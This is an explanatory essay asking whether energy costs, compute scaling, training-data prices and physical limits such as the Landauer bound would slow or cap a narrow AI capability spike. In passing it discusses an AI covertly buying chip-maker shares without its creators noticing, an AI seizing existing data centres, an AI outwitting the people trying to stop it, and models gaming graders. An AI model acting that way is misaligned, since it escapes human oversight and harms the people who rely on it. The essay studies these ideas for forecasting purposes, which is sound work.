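# Would energy costs and real-world frictions flatten a sharp AI capability spike?

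## What is a capability spike, and what would it mean to flatten one?

A capability spike is a large, fast improvement in an artificial intelligence (AI) system's ability at a narrow range of tasks, with little change in its ability at other tasks. For example, a system would have spiked in chemistry if it went from undergraduate level to beyond any human chemist in a few months but got no better at driving or contract law. Spikes matter in debates about how suddenly AI might overtake people, because a spike in AI research or weapons design could have large effects before the system became good at everything.

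One reply to that worry is that becoming very good at even one kind of problem takes large amounts of energy, data and machinery, which nobody can add quickly. On this view, the apparent spike would turn out to be a gradual rise in capability.

The problem space is the set of all tasks a system might face, arranged so that similar tasks lie close together. For example, proving one theorem in number theory is close to proving another, but far from folding a shirt. If a system's ability at each task is pictured as height above this space, a capability spike is a tall, narrow peak that rose quickly. This is only an analogy, since there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two tasks, and tasks that seem similar to a person may be far apart for a machine.

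### Jaggedness

Researchers call that mismatch jaggedness, meaning that current AI models do well at some tasks and badly at others that seem no harder to people. Helen Toner, in the talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* (2025), traces the word to a study that the business scholar Ethan Mollick co-authored. Toner's main example, now dated, is that the leading models of 2024 answered about half the questions on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science, but struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. Jaggedness also affects people who use these models. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment at Boston Consulting Group in which consultants working with OpenAI's GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within the model's range, but did substantially worse on tasks outside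 it.

At Google DeepMind, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure the unevenness. For each task they compare the model with people:

z = (model's score − average human score) / standard deviation of human scores

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average, so z is the number of standard deviations by which the model scores above or below people. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the z values across all the tasks. A model that beat people by the same margin on every task would have an index of zero. In a worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a z of 1.99 on competition mathematics and −1.02 on visual puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, had z values of 2.29 and 0.47, and the index fell to 0.91 because the newer model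 improved more on the puzzles than on mathematics. Two tests are too few to draw conclusions about a model, and Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only as an illustration.

The index is poorly suited to this question partly because Morris and colleagues cap each z value, at 3 in their example, so that extreme results do not swamp the rest. A cap like that would hide how high the most extreme results are, which is what people worry about. Jaggedness also describes a model at one moment, whereas a capability spike is a jump between two moments, so a very jagged model may have become that way slowly.

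Toner gives several reasons to think the unevenness might last. Training works especially well where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and code. Other work depends on unwritten context, involves adversaries trying to make the system fail, or requires physical labor. If this is right, spikes should appear first in subjects with checkable answers, and the jump in AI mathematics during 2026 fits this. Toner adds that AI could stay uneven and still be very disruptive.

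### Takeoff, by the clock and by the economy

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. People disagree about how fast it would be, and they measure its speed in different ways.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, measures takeoff speed in clock time. According to *Superintelligence 6* (2014), a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, uses economic growth instead. According to the research group AI Impacts, he defines takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year. The world economy now grows at around 3 percent, which doubles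 it in 23 or 24 years, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be very fast by historical standards. Tom Davidson's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy measures takeoff by the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, by economic value, and AI that could automate all of them.

The same takeoff can be slow by one of these measures and fast by another. The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes AI that improves gradually for years while it makes up only a small part of the economy. It has little effect on total output until it is almost transformative, and then growth rises sharply. That takeoff would be slow in calendar time but fast by Christiano's test. Sarma and colleagues point to the reverse case, in which capabilities advance rapidly inside a laboratory but don't affect growth figures because nobody has deployed them yet.

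A spike is narrower than a takeoff and need not lead to one. The usual link between them is AI research, since a system with a spike there can help build its successor, which helps build the next. But a narrow spike might matter without that loop. One commenter on *Superintelligence 6* argued that a system need only be very good at one thing civilisation depends on, such as warfare or financial trading, and able to outwit the people trying to stop it.

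### What ability costs

AI systems use computing power at two stages. Training is the long calculation that adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs well, and most of it happens before release. Running the model means using it to answer questions or do work, and each use costs money. If a model is very expensive to train but cheap to run, its abilities can spread to millions of copies once somebody has paid for the training. If each answer takes an enormous calculation, few people could afford to use the abilities at the top of the spike, even after training was finished.

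Compute is the amount of calculation available or used, measured in arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP). Every operation runs on a physical chip and uses electricity, which is why energy matters to this question. Sarma and colleagues report that the compute used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. Effective compute, the central quantity in Davidson's report, is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

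Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 10²⁵ operations. The next year it runs twice as many chips for just as long, for a total of 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Its researchers have also found a method that needs only a quarter of the operations for the same result. The new run therefore has 2 × 4 = 8 times the effective compute of the old one, while the electricity bill has roughly doubled. If the laboratory had bought no new chips, the better method would still have given it four times the effective compute for the same electricity bill as before.

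### The argument as four premises and a conclusion

People who argue about AI risk tend to leave steps out. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to take apart 1,943 conclusions that guests had put forward on the Lex Fridman podcast, and found at least one unstated premise behind 76 percent of them. On existential risk, the guests disagreed mainly in their forecasts and in their beliefs about what causes what. They seldom disagreed about present facts. The cost argument is a mixture of forecasts and causal claims, so it is worth writing out in full:

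1. Ability in any region of problem space costs energy, data and equipment.
2. The price rises steeply near the frontier, so that each further gain costs much more than the one before.
3. The inputs grow slowly, because power plants, chip factories and laboratories take years to build.
4. Nothing cheap can replace those inputs.
5. So a spike becomes a slope.

Much of the support for premise 2 comes from scaling laws, the measured regularities that link a model's performance to its compute and data. Bostrom's chapter offers a compact way to see how the premises fit together. In *Superintelligence 6* the formula reads:

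rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power, the numerator, is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance, the denominator, is how hard the system is to improve. Under Premise 2, recalcitrance rises, and under Premises 3 and 4, optimization power doesn't grow fast enough to make up for it. Bostrom instead expected optimization power to rise as AI joined the effort and recalcitrance to probably fall, so he concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely.

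The conclusion needs all four premises. Rising prices do not limit a buyer whose budget grows just as fast, and a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips can still make progress if its methods keep improving.

Premise 3 also has a gap. The world's total stock of power and chips grows slowly, but the share going to one region of problem space can change in an afternoon. A company that had used 1 percent of its compute for mathematics could use 50 percent next week, a fiftyfold increase, without new power lines. It could make an increase that large only once, because the share can't exceed 100 percent, but one such increase may be enough for a narrow spike.

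Critics have two main objections. The software objection is to premise 4, that nothing cheap can replace the inputs. Better algorithms do replace them, as when the laboratory in the example got four times the effective compute from the same chips. The existing-systems objection is to premise 3, that the inputs grow slowly. An AI, or the company that owns it, does not have to wait for new factories and data centres if it can buy, rent or take over existing ones and employ the people who work there.

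Bostrom's chapter contains early forms of both. Algorithms might improve suddenly if one last insight arrived when everything else was ready. A project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more hardware, and a system that could read might absorb the whole internet. A commenter under *Superintelligence 6* objects that these shortcuts don't need human-level intelligence, so developers would probably have used them up on the way to building it. That has held up fairly well for text. Today's models learn from a large part of the public web during training, and Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that they will exhaust the stock of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032.

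In current expert debate, the view closest to the cost argument is what Sarma and colleagues call the "persistent bottleneck" position. Its holders think AI that far exceeds people in nearly all fields might arrive a decade or more after AI that can fully automate research and development, because of diminishing returns to algorithmic progress or limits in hardware, data or theory. Christiano, a gradualist, holds a different view: he expects dramatic acceleration, but without a sudden break.

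### Lower, slower or less consequential

"Flattening" can refer to three separate claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others. A hypothetical model that designs medicines illustrates the difference.

Costs might make the spike lower. For example, a model could level off at the standard of a good specialist because the next step up would take a hundred times the compute and nobody would pay for it. The model would then remain less capable than it could have been, however long anyone waited.

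Real-world frictions might slow the spike. A model could still reach the same peak capability, but in ten years instead of one, because the data centre has to wait for a connection to the electricity grid.

Or the spike might be less consequential. The model could reach the top within a year and produce a thousand promising drugs, but patients might see none of them for a decade because clinical trials would take as long as they do now. Electricity is a precedent for this kind of delay. Sarma and colleagues note that it took decades to produce measurable gains in productivity.

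The four premises are about acquiring ability, so they bear on a spike's height and speed. Showing that a spike would be less consequential takes a second argument, about effects instead of ability. It would say that acting on the world also takes energy and equipment, and that the supply of these also grows slowly. This argument could hold even if the first one fails. The reduced effects would then show up in Christiano's measure but not in Bostrom's, which times only capability.

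A less consequential spike is not necessarily safer. Sarma and colleagues write that some people especially worry about fast progress inside laboratories that has little economic effect, because outsiders would see little of it until a company decided to deploy.

### Hawkins and Kruel

The argument that resources limit AI growth is older than the current generation of AI. Jeff Hawkins, founder of Palm and the brain-inspired computing company Numenta, told IEEE Spectrum for its 2008 special report *The Singularity* that "exponential growth requires the exponential consumption of resources (matter, energy, and time)" and that such consumption always meets limits. He expected machines more intelligent than people, and thought they might come quickly, but he ruled out endless growth. His claim is about how high capability can go, and it takes premise 4 for granted: if efficiency can rise, ability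 can grow for some time on a fixed supply of matter and energy.

A web page from November 2011, *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, collected Hawkins's remark with others like it and answered each in a line or two. Its reply to Hawkins was that physical limits exist but "easily allow the intelligence required to transform the solar system." This is a fair answer to a claim about how intelligent AI could become, but it has no bearing on how fast AI could improve, since progress toward a distant limit could be fast or slow.

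The same page records an argument by a writer using the name rwallace that a sudden jump needs a lopsided starting point, as when an ape with a highly developed brain gains the one faculty it lacks. The writer also claimed that computers were not developing in a lopsided way, which is hard to defend given what is now known about how uneven AI capabilities are.

Alexander Kruel put the energy version most directly, in the 2011 post *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*. Kruel had the impression that it takes "a lot more energy to get a bit more complexity." He compared intelligence to a searchlight. Growth would run away only if each increase in brightness extended the beam by more than the distance to the next discovery had grown, and Kruel saw no reason to expect that. If improvement uses more resources than it returns, a rational machine might instead pursue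 its goals with the intelligence it already has. This is an early form of premise 2, but Kruel gave no measurements and conceded that nobody knew whether intelligence quickly runs into diminishing returns.

On premise 3, Kruel argued more concretely that without advanced nanotechnology, an AI would have to buy shares in chip makers, get them to produce more processors and rely on people for many tasks, all without its creators noticing. It would have to do this with the intelligence it started with, because it would not yet have the resources to improve itself. Kruel thought this dependence on existing industry would slow the AI down, whereas critics who raise the existing-systems objection think the same factories and workers would give it a head start.

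One challenge in Kruel's post was to explain why no learning algorithm had taught itself chess from the rules alone. DeepMind's AlphaZero did so in 2017 by playing against itself, and the same method worked for Go and shogi. AlphaZero became far stronger than any human player at all three games but could do nothing else.

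## Why should skill at one kind of problem cost so much?

DeepMind trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, and nothing the chess copy learned helped the Go copy. A theorem from the 1990s suggests that skill has to be somewhat specialized in this way. It bears on premise 1, that ability in any region of problem space requires energy, data and equipment, and one well-known AI researcher has used it to argue that an intelligence explosion is impossible.

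### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, study search, which means looking through possible solutions for a good one. They take a finite set X of possible solutions and a finite set Y of possible costs. A problem is any function f that gives each solution in X a cost in Y. A search algorithm picks the next solution to examine on the basis of the solutions and costs it has already seen, and it never examines the same one twice. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂, and any number of steps m,

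Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where d is the list of costs found after m steps, P is the probability of getting that list, and the sum runs over every possible problem f. Any measure of success that depends only on d therefore has the same average for every algorithm, including random search.

For example, if each of three closed boxes either holds a coin or is empty, there are eight possible arrangements. Whichever box a searcher opens first, it holds a coin in four of them. Four arrangements then fit what the searcher has seen, and whichever box comes next holds a coin in two of those. Across all eight arrangements, no rule for choosing boxes beats choosing at random. A searcher who knows that coins tend to lie side by side can do better, but only because that knowledge makes some arrangements more likely than others.

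An algorithm that beats random search on one class of problems therefore does worse than random search on the rest. Wolpert and Macready describe good performance as a match between an algorithm and the problems it faces. An advantage on one class of problems has to come from information about that class.

This supports only part of premise 1. Wolpert and Macready count how many solutions an algorithm examines and leave out running time, so energy and money don't appear in the theorem. The theorem shows that skill requires information, but getting that information could take little energy or money.

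### Chollet's argument and the structured world

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, used the theorem in a 2017 essay to argue against the intelligence explosion. He wrote that it proves "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence", so intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem. He argued that the Go programs of the time were specialised in Go, an octopus in being an octopus and a human in being human. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, quotes the passage. In a summary reproduced in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet adds that our environment, not our brains, is currently the bottleneck to our intelligence. If so, a machine that kept redesigning its own brain would soon stop gaining much from the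 changes.

The standard reply is that the theorem averages over all possible problems, almost all of which are pure noise. AISafety.info argues that an AI only has to perform well in our universe, which has a great deal of structure.

MIRI's reply illustrates the point with coin flips. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of heads on the next flip as

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

after M heads and N tails. Suppose a coin lands heads 73 percent of the time. The rule gets to roughly three quarters within a dozen flips and to about 73 percent after a couple of hundred. A predictor with the figure of 73 percent built in has an advantage only during the early flips, and it would fail badly on a coin that landed heads 7 percent of the time, which Laplace's rule would also learn. The general method pays a couple of hundred observations for its generality, which is not much.

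Wolpert and Macready partly anticipated this reply. They warned that structure alone doesn't justify any particular algorithm, because the algorithm has to reflect that structure. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, offer evidence that neural networks do reflect it. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. Real datasets compress well, whereas nearly all random ones barely compress. Goldblum and colleagues turned tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays into images, then trained convolutional networks on them. These networks were designed for photographs, but they still learned patterns that held for new cases. Language models also assigned higher probability to simple sequences than to complicated ones, even before training.

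The same work includes a formula that puts a rough price on information. With probability 1 − δ,

error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

where n is the number of training examples and K is the length in bits of the shortest description of the rule that the model has learned. Suppose somebody wants 95 percent confidence that the two error rates are within five percentage points of each other. A rule that takes 100 bits to write down needs about 14,000 examples, and a rule of 1,000 bits needs about 140,000. These numbers are sufficient, and a learner may get by with far fewer. But they suggest that the price of a region depends mostly on how complicated its patterns are.

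So Chollet's conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem, but a weak form of premise 1 still holds, that skill at a new kind of problem takes some resources. In a forum thread on the essay, *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, one commenter dismissed the use of the theorem but thought Chollet's argument about bottlenecks was valid. According to the thread's first post, the idea is that each step up in intelligence might take more intelligence than the step before. This is close to premise 2, that the resources needed rise steeply near the frontier.

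### How a model acquires the information

The cheapest source of information is usually data that people have already produced. DeepMind first trained the original AlphaGo on many human Go games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used none and reached a far superhuman level after three days of playing against itself, as MIRI points out. DeepMind could replace human data with compute because a computer can simulate Go perfectly and score every game with very little computation. In subjects where nobody can write down the rules, some of the information has to come from physical experiments, which are slower.

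Companies now use the same idea to teach language models specialist skills. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model to make the successful strategies more likely. Barber and Denain, who gathered answers from 18 people at AI laboratories and the start-ups that supply them, explain that the model learns nothing if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, because there is nothing to compare. Several of these people wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3 percent, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Once a model succeeds about 70 percent of the time, a developer might drop the task for harder ones.

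A model that succeeds 2 percent of the time needs 50 attempts, on average, for one success. At one in a million, it needs a million attempts. Trial and error therefore works well on tasks slightly beyond a model's current ability but very badly on tasks far beyond it. To teach a model a much harder skill, developers need a series of increasingly difficult tasks. This is a reason to expect a spike to come more slowly, although a computer can get through a long series quickly if each attempt takes only minutes.

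### The price of the next improvement

The main evidence for premise 2 comes from scaling laws. For language models, a common form is

loss = floor + a × C^(−α)

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. C is training compute, and the floor is the unpredictability that no model could remove. Researchers fit the constants a and α to measurements, and α often comes out between 0.05 and 0.1. The part of the loss above the floor is the reducible loss. Halving it takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute:

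| α | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 times as much |
| 0.05 | 2²⁰, or about a million times as much |

Halving it again multiplies the compute required by the same factor. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) say that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes five years and a millionfold increase ten. They estimate that effective compute, which also counts better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year, which would shorten those periods to three and six years.

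These numbers support premise 2 less strongly than they seem to, because loss is not the same as capability. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will finish the task in 0.6 percent of attempts. At 99 percent per step it finishes 37 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent it finishes 90 percent. Gradual improvement at each step can therefore produce a jump in the number of finished tasks. Loss is also an average over all kinds of text. If chemistry makes up a thousandth of the text, a model's ability in chemistry could spike while its average loss hardly moved.

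Genewein and colleagues think the hard part of forecasting is predicting how compute translates into capability. Scaling laws have predicted benchmark results well over a limited range, but simple versions sometimes fail. Exponential growth in effective compute might produce linear or exponential growth in capability, or something in between. The evidence for Premise 2 is therefore strong for loss but much weaker for the abilities people worry about.

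A better algorithm can also change the curve. It can cut the compute needed for all training by a fixed factor, as the method in the earlier example did when it needed only a quarter of the compute, but the next halving still takes a thousand times more compute than the last one. Or it can raise α, which reduces how quickly the compute needed grows with every later improvement. If α rises from 0.05 to 0.1, each halving multiplies the compute needed by a thousand instead of a million.

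Outsiders know little about how much models improve with more reinforcement learning. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated this from charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Using 100 times more computation per answer raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from about 20 to 80 percent, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. Ord concluded that matching the larger gain would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, describes his estimate and objects that the charts have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis. In a separate comparison, at a much smaller scale, a newer training method gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as an older one. Ord's figure probably describes an early method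 that OpenAI had little reason to make efficient, since reinforcement learning was then a small part of the total training cost.

### What specialist skill costs now

Companies now buy specialist skill in a market with known prices. They mostly buy tasks, each with an automatic grader, and environments, which are simulated workplaces such as a copy of a spreadsheet program or a code repository. Barber and Denain report that most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, though a complex software task occasionally costs $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a product like Slack costs around $300,000. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI has bought hundreds of the website copies.

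Experts are expensive too. Recruiters were offering civil rights lawyers up to $400 an hour to help train models, and specialists in condensed matter physics $170, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Mercor, which finds such experts, says it has reached $2 billion in annual recurring revenue, according to Lazarus's *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (2026). In China, one record of a user's behaviour in an application costs 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440), and a complete record of a piece of work costs about 10,000 yuan, according to 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026).

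Compute adds to the cost of training. Mechanize, a company that sells training tasks, gives an example in which a model makes 64 attempts at a task and uses 500,000 tokens (fragments of text) on each. At $15 per million tokens, that costs $480, or $2,400 if a laboratory uses the task in five training runs. Mechanize has a commercial reason to stress this figure, because it makes expensive tasks look like good value.

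Suppose a laboratory wants expert-level skill in one profession, and that 10,000 tasks and 20 environments are enough, though both numbers are guesses. At the upper end of the usual prices, the tasks would cost $20 million, the environments $6 million and the compute $24 million, for a total of $50 million. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on compute for research and development in 2026. The project would cost about a quarter of one percent of that.

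A company that wants its models to handle every profession would have to spend that budget many times over. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, counts more than 800 occupations in the United States, each with work that nobody has yet tested models on. At $50 million each, covering them all would cost about $40 billion. Foody runs Mercor and profits if customers believe that every job needs its own data. Still, if the estimate is roughly right, these costs are a much bigger obstacle to broad competence than to a narrow spike.

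Quality is hard to maintain even with more money. One founder told Barber and Denain that "maintaining quality while scaling is the number one bottleneck". Models learn to get high scores without doing the task, and preventing this takes many rounds of checking. 硅星人 reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding test, and that 59.4 percent of the 138 problems examined in a spot check had serious flaws. Buyers have also begun to test whether the data they bought improved their models, and they blacklist suppliers whose data is very poor. All this checking takes staff and time, so it slows a capability spike more than it reduces the spike's height.

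These prices are also limited as evidence because they are for tasks that a human expert can write and check. They indicate what it costs to approach expert level. Beyond that level, no expert can supply a reference answer. Training can continue where a program can still verify the result, as with a mathematical proof, but for other tasks there is no market price. The prices confirm premise 1, although a large company can easily afford them. They are little evidence for or against premise 2.

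### Paying once and paying every time

Nearly all of the $50 million is a one-time cost. If people then use the skill a million times, that cost comes to about $50 per use, which does little to limit the consequences of a spike.

According to Epoch AI's summary, Ord argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer chains of reasoning. Those chains add to the cost of every use. Epoch AI agrees about the initial cost but doubts that it will last. It estimates that the price of a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year, so at the faster rate a task that cost $50,000 at first would cost $500 after two years.

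If the trend holds, high costs per use therefore delay the spread of an ability by a few years at most. They are even less of a barrier where one success is enough, because a company looking for a new battery material, or an attacker looking for one serious flaw in widely used software, might be willing to pay $50,000 for a single answer.

### Transfer

The argument so far assumes that somebody pays separately for skill at each kind of problem. Critics of the cost argument can reply that this may not be necessary, because a company that trains a general model on text, code and mathematics might find that the model has also become good at chemistry. The skill at chemistry would then be a by-product that cost almost nothing extra.

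There is some evidence that problems have enough in common for this to happen. Goldblum and colleagues note that engineers once designed separate methods for images, language and tables, but a single design, the transformer, can now handle all of them. In a 2017 essay on The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, a committed sceptic of superintelligence, proposed a broad "no free lunch principle", that adapting a network to one task makes it worse at others. He compared a superintelligence to an animal fitter than every other species in every environment, which he considered easy to define but impossible to build. In a later note, he stood by the principle but conceded that individual systems now do very well at many tasks.

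However, a single design that can learn many subjects, each from its own data, may not gain skill in one subject from training in another. Companies' spending suggests that this transfer between subjects is incomplete. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on training environments, and Epoch AI observes that much of the effort since o1 has gone into extending reinforcement learning to subjects other than mathematics and code. Companies would have little reason to spend money this way if skill in mathematics and code carried over by itself. One founder also told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but don't transfer as well to other abilities.

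Even partial transfer weakens the cost argument. A model can't learn by trial and error until it sometimes succeeds, and general training often gets it from never succeeding to succeeding 2 percent of the time. After that, a company pays only to raise the success rate further. Foody makes a similar point about businesses, which can start from a capable open model and specialise it "with a fraction of the resources required at the frontier". The price of a narrow skill depends heavily on how good the general model already is, and should fall as general models improve.

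Transfer also makes a narrow spike less likely, because whatever improves ability in chemistry through transfer will tend to improve it in neighbouring subjects too. The result would look more like a general rise in ability than a tall peak. A general rise could be just as fast, so this offers little reassurance to anyone worried about takeoff.

The skill that matters most for takeoff is improving AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguish this narrow ability from broad ability at economically valuable work, and point out that AI could speed up its own development without getting much better at anything else. A company that wanted this would need to buy skill in only one area. Barber and Denain found that code and mathematics already had the most training tasks, and that tasks in AI research were also for sale.

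## What limit does physics set on intelligence per joule?

Premise 1 is that ability in any region of problem space takes energy, and physics does set a minimum on the energy computing needs. If AI systems already ran close to that minimum, more computing would always take more electricity, but if they run far above it, better chips could do much more computing with the electricity a company already has.

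### The Landauer limit

The minimum comes from erasing information. Suppose a memory cell holds one bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a computer resets it to 0 whatever it held before. Two possible states have become one. The cell's entropy, a measure of how many states it might be in, has fallen by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin). The second law of thermodynamics says that total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much as the cell lost. They gain it by absorbing heat, and an amount of heat Q at temperature T adds entropy of Q / T. Therefore

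Q ≥ k T ln 2

The Landauer limit, which Rolf Landauer published in 1961, is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, it is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. One joule, the energy a one-watt device uses in a second, is enough to erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

### How far above the limit chips run

According to NVIDIA's specifications, a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of its current Rubin chips does 7 × 10²⁰ operations a second on 8-bit numbers at full speed, which works out at 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. The chip alone uses about 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, based on the 2.3-kilowatt power rating reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*. Real workloads rarely reach full speed, so they use somewhat more energy per operation.

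Even an ideal conventional chip would have to erase several bits per operation. If it multiplies two 8-bit numbers and keeps only an 8-bit answer, it loses 8 of the original 16 bits. Forethought's rough research note *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) adds a little for intermediate steps and rounds the total to 10 bits. The minimum energy for one operation is then about 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, and a Rubin chip uses about five million times as much.

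CMOS, the standard way of building chips, could close only a small part of that gap, according to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). A transistor has to hold well over the Landauer minimum energy, or random heat would flip it, and a conventional chip wastes most of that energy each time the transistor switches. Ho and colleagues estimate that one 4-bit operation switches between 30 and 3,000 transistors. Sending one bit through the wires across a chip takes about 600 femtojoules (6 × 10⁻¹³ joules), four times as much as a whole 16-bit operation.

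Ho and colleagues' best estimate of the ceiling is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. NVIDIA's site would reach about 1.4 × 10¹³, so efficiency could still improve about 300-fold. In 2023, Ho and colleagues estimated the possible improvement at about 200-fold, but they aimed only to get within a factor of ten. They also report that energy efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years since 2000. At that pace, a 300-fold gain would take 22 years. More efficient chips are therefore unlikely to cause a sudden spike unless AI greatly speeds up both their design and manufacture.

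### An energy floor for learning

The Landauer limit concerns erasing, but Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, show that a similar limit applies to learning. They count the new bits of information about the structure of its environment that a system holds in memory after a period of learning. Under standard assumptions about how the system exchanges heat with its surroundings,

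new bits learned ≤ (ΔS + Q / T) / (k ln 2)

where Q is the heat released and ΔS is the change in the entropy of the system's memory. A memory of fixed size that stays in use for a long time has, on average, no change in entropy. ΔS is then zero, and the most that a system can learn is 1 / (k T ln 2), or 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule at room temperature. This makes intuitive sense: a full memory can take in something new only by overwriting something old, and overwriting is a form of erasing.

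A reversible computer uses only steps that can run backwards, so it erases nothing as it works and can avoid the Landauer limit during the computation itself. Takahashi and Hayashi prove that such a machine could copy any number of bits into a blank memory while releasing almost no heat, though the copying would have to go extremely slowly. But blanking the memory first takes at least the Landauer limit in energy for each bit. Quantum computers have the same problem, because their logical steps are reversible but preparing them in a known state and resetting them afterwards is not. When preparation and reset are counted, no known kind of computer avoids the limit, so energy efficiency can't improve forever.

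In practice, training uses far more energy than the physical minimum. Takahashi and Hayashi compare two small language models from the Pythia family, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The larger one took an extra 4.4 × 10⁹ joules to train. It predicts text better, which would save 4.5 × 10⁸ bits in compressing a billion tokens, so the extra training gained about 0.1 bits per joule. But that figure would be ten times as high for a test text ten times as long. The larger model's size gives a firmer bound. A billion parameters at 16 bits each can hold at most 1.6 × 10¹⁰ bits, and training took about 7.3 × 10⁹ joules, so the model can't have stored more than about 2 bits per joule, which is some 20 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) short of the limit.

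No training method is likely to get anywhere near the limit, because it covers only the energy needed to store what a system has learned, not to do the calculations needed to find it. Still, the size of the gap matters for premise 2, that each further gain takes much more resources than the one before. Takahashi and Hayashi attribute the diminishing returns in today's training to algorithms and engineering losses, and hardly at all to thermodynamics. Physics therefore gives no reason to think that the diminishing returns are permanent.

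Bits per joule is also a poor measure of intelligence, since some bits are useless. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (Djordjevic, 2026) gives an example of two learners that can each store one bit. One stores the bit it needs to decide how to act, and the other stores irrelevant noise. Both release the same heat, but the second has learned nothing useful.

Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, tries to connect energy to performance directly. Perrier scores a system's intelligence as its weighted average success on a set of tasks, and derives the bound

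power / intelligence ≥ (k T ln 2 × F) / (α × τ)

Here τ is the length of time, F is the factor by which real hardware exceeds the Landauer limit, and α is the most intelligence that one irreversible operation can yield. The bound assumes that intelligence is at most proportional to the number of irreversible operations, and Perrier acknowledges that nobody knows how generally this holds. Nobody has measured α either. If a better algorithm doubled α, the minimum power would halve. Physics sets the minimum energy for an erasure but not the number of erasures a piece of reasoning needs, so the bound does little to answer the software objection.

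Perrier also expects specialised systems to need less energy than general ones but to be less flexible. If so, a narrow capability spike would use less energy than an equal rise in ability across all tasks.

### Are brains close to the limit?

Nobody can calculate α, so estimates of the energy intelligence needs often start from the human brain, which runs on 10 to 20 watts. Jacob Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency* argues that brains are within about a factor of ten of the practical limits for energy. Cannell, an engineer who has worked on AI and graphics chips, adds up three energy requirements. A switch that rarely fails needs up to about 50 times the Landauer minimum. Wires lose energy along their whole length. A synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, performs a kind of analog multiplication that takes about 100,000 charged particles to match 8-bit precision. By this estimate,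 the brain's wiring and synapses would each need 0.1 to 1 watt, compared with the 10 watts Cannell takes the brain to use.

If this is right, takeoff should be slower, because by the time engineers had built AI that matched the brain, they would have already made most of the possible hardware improvements, leaving few for the AI to find.

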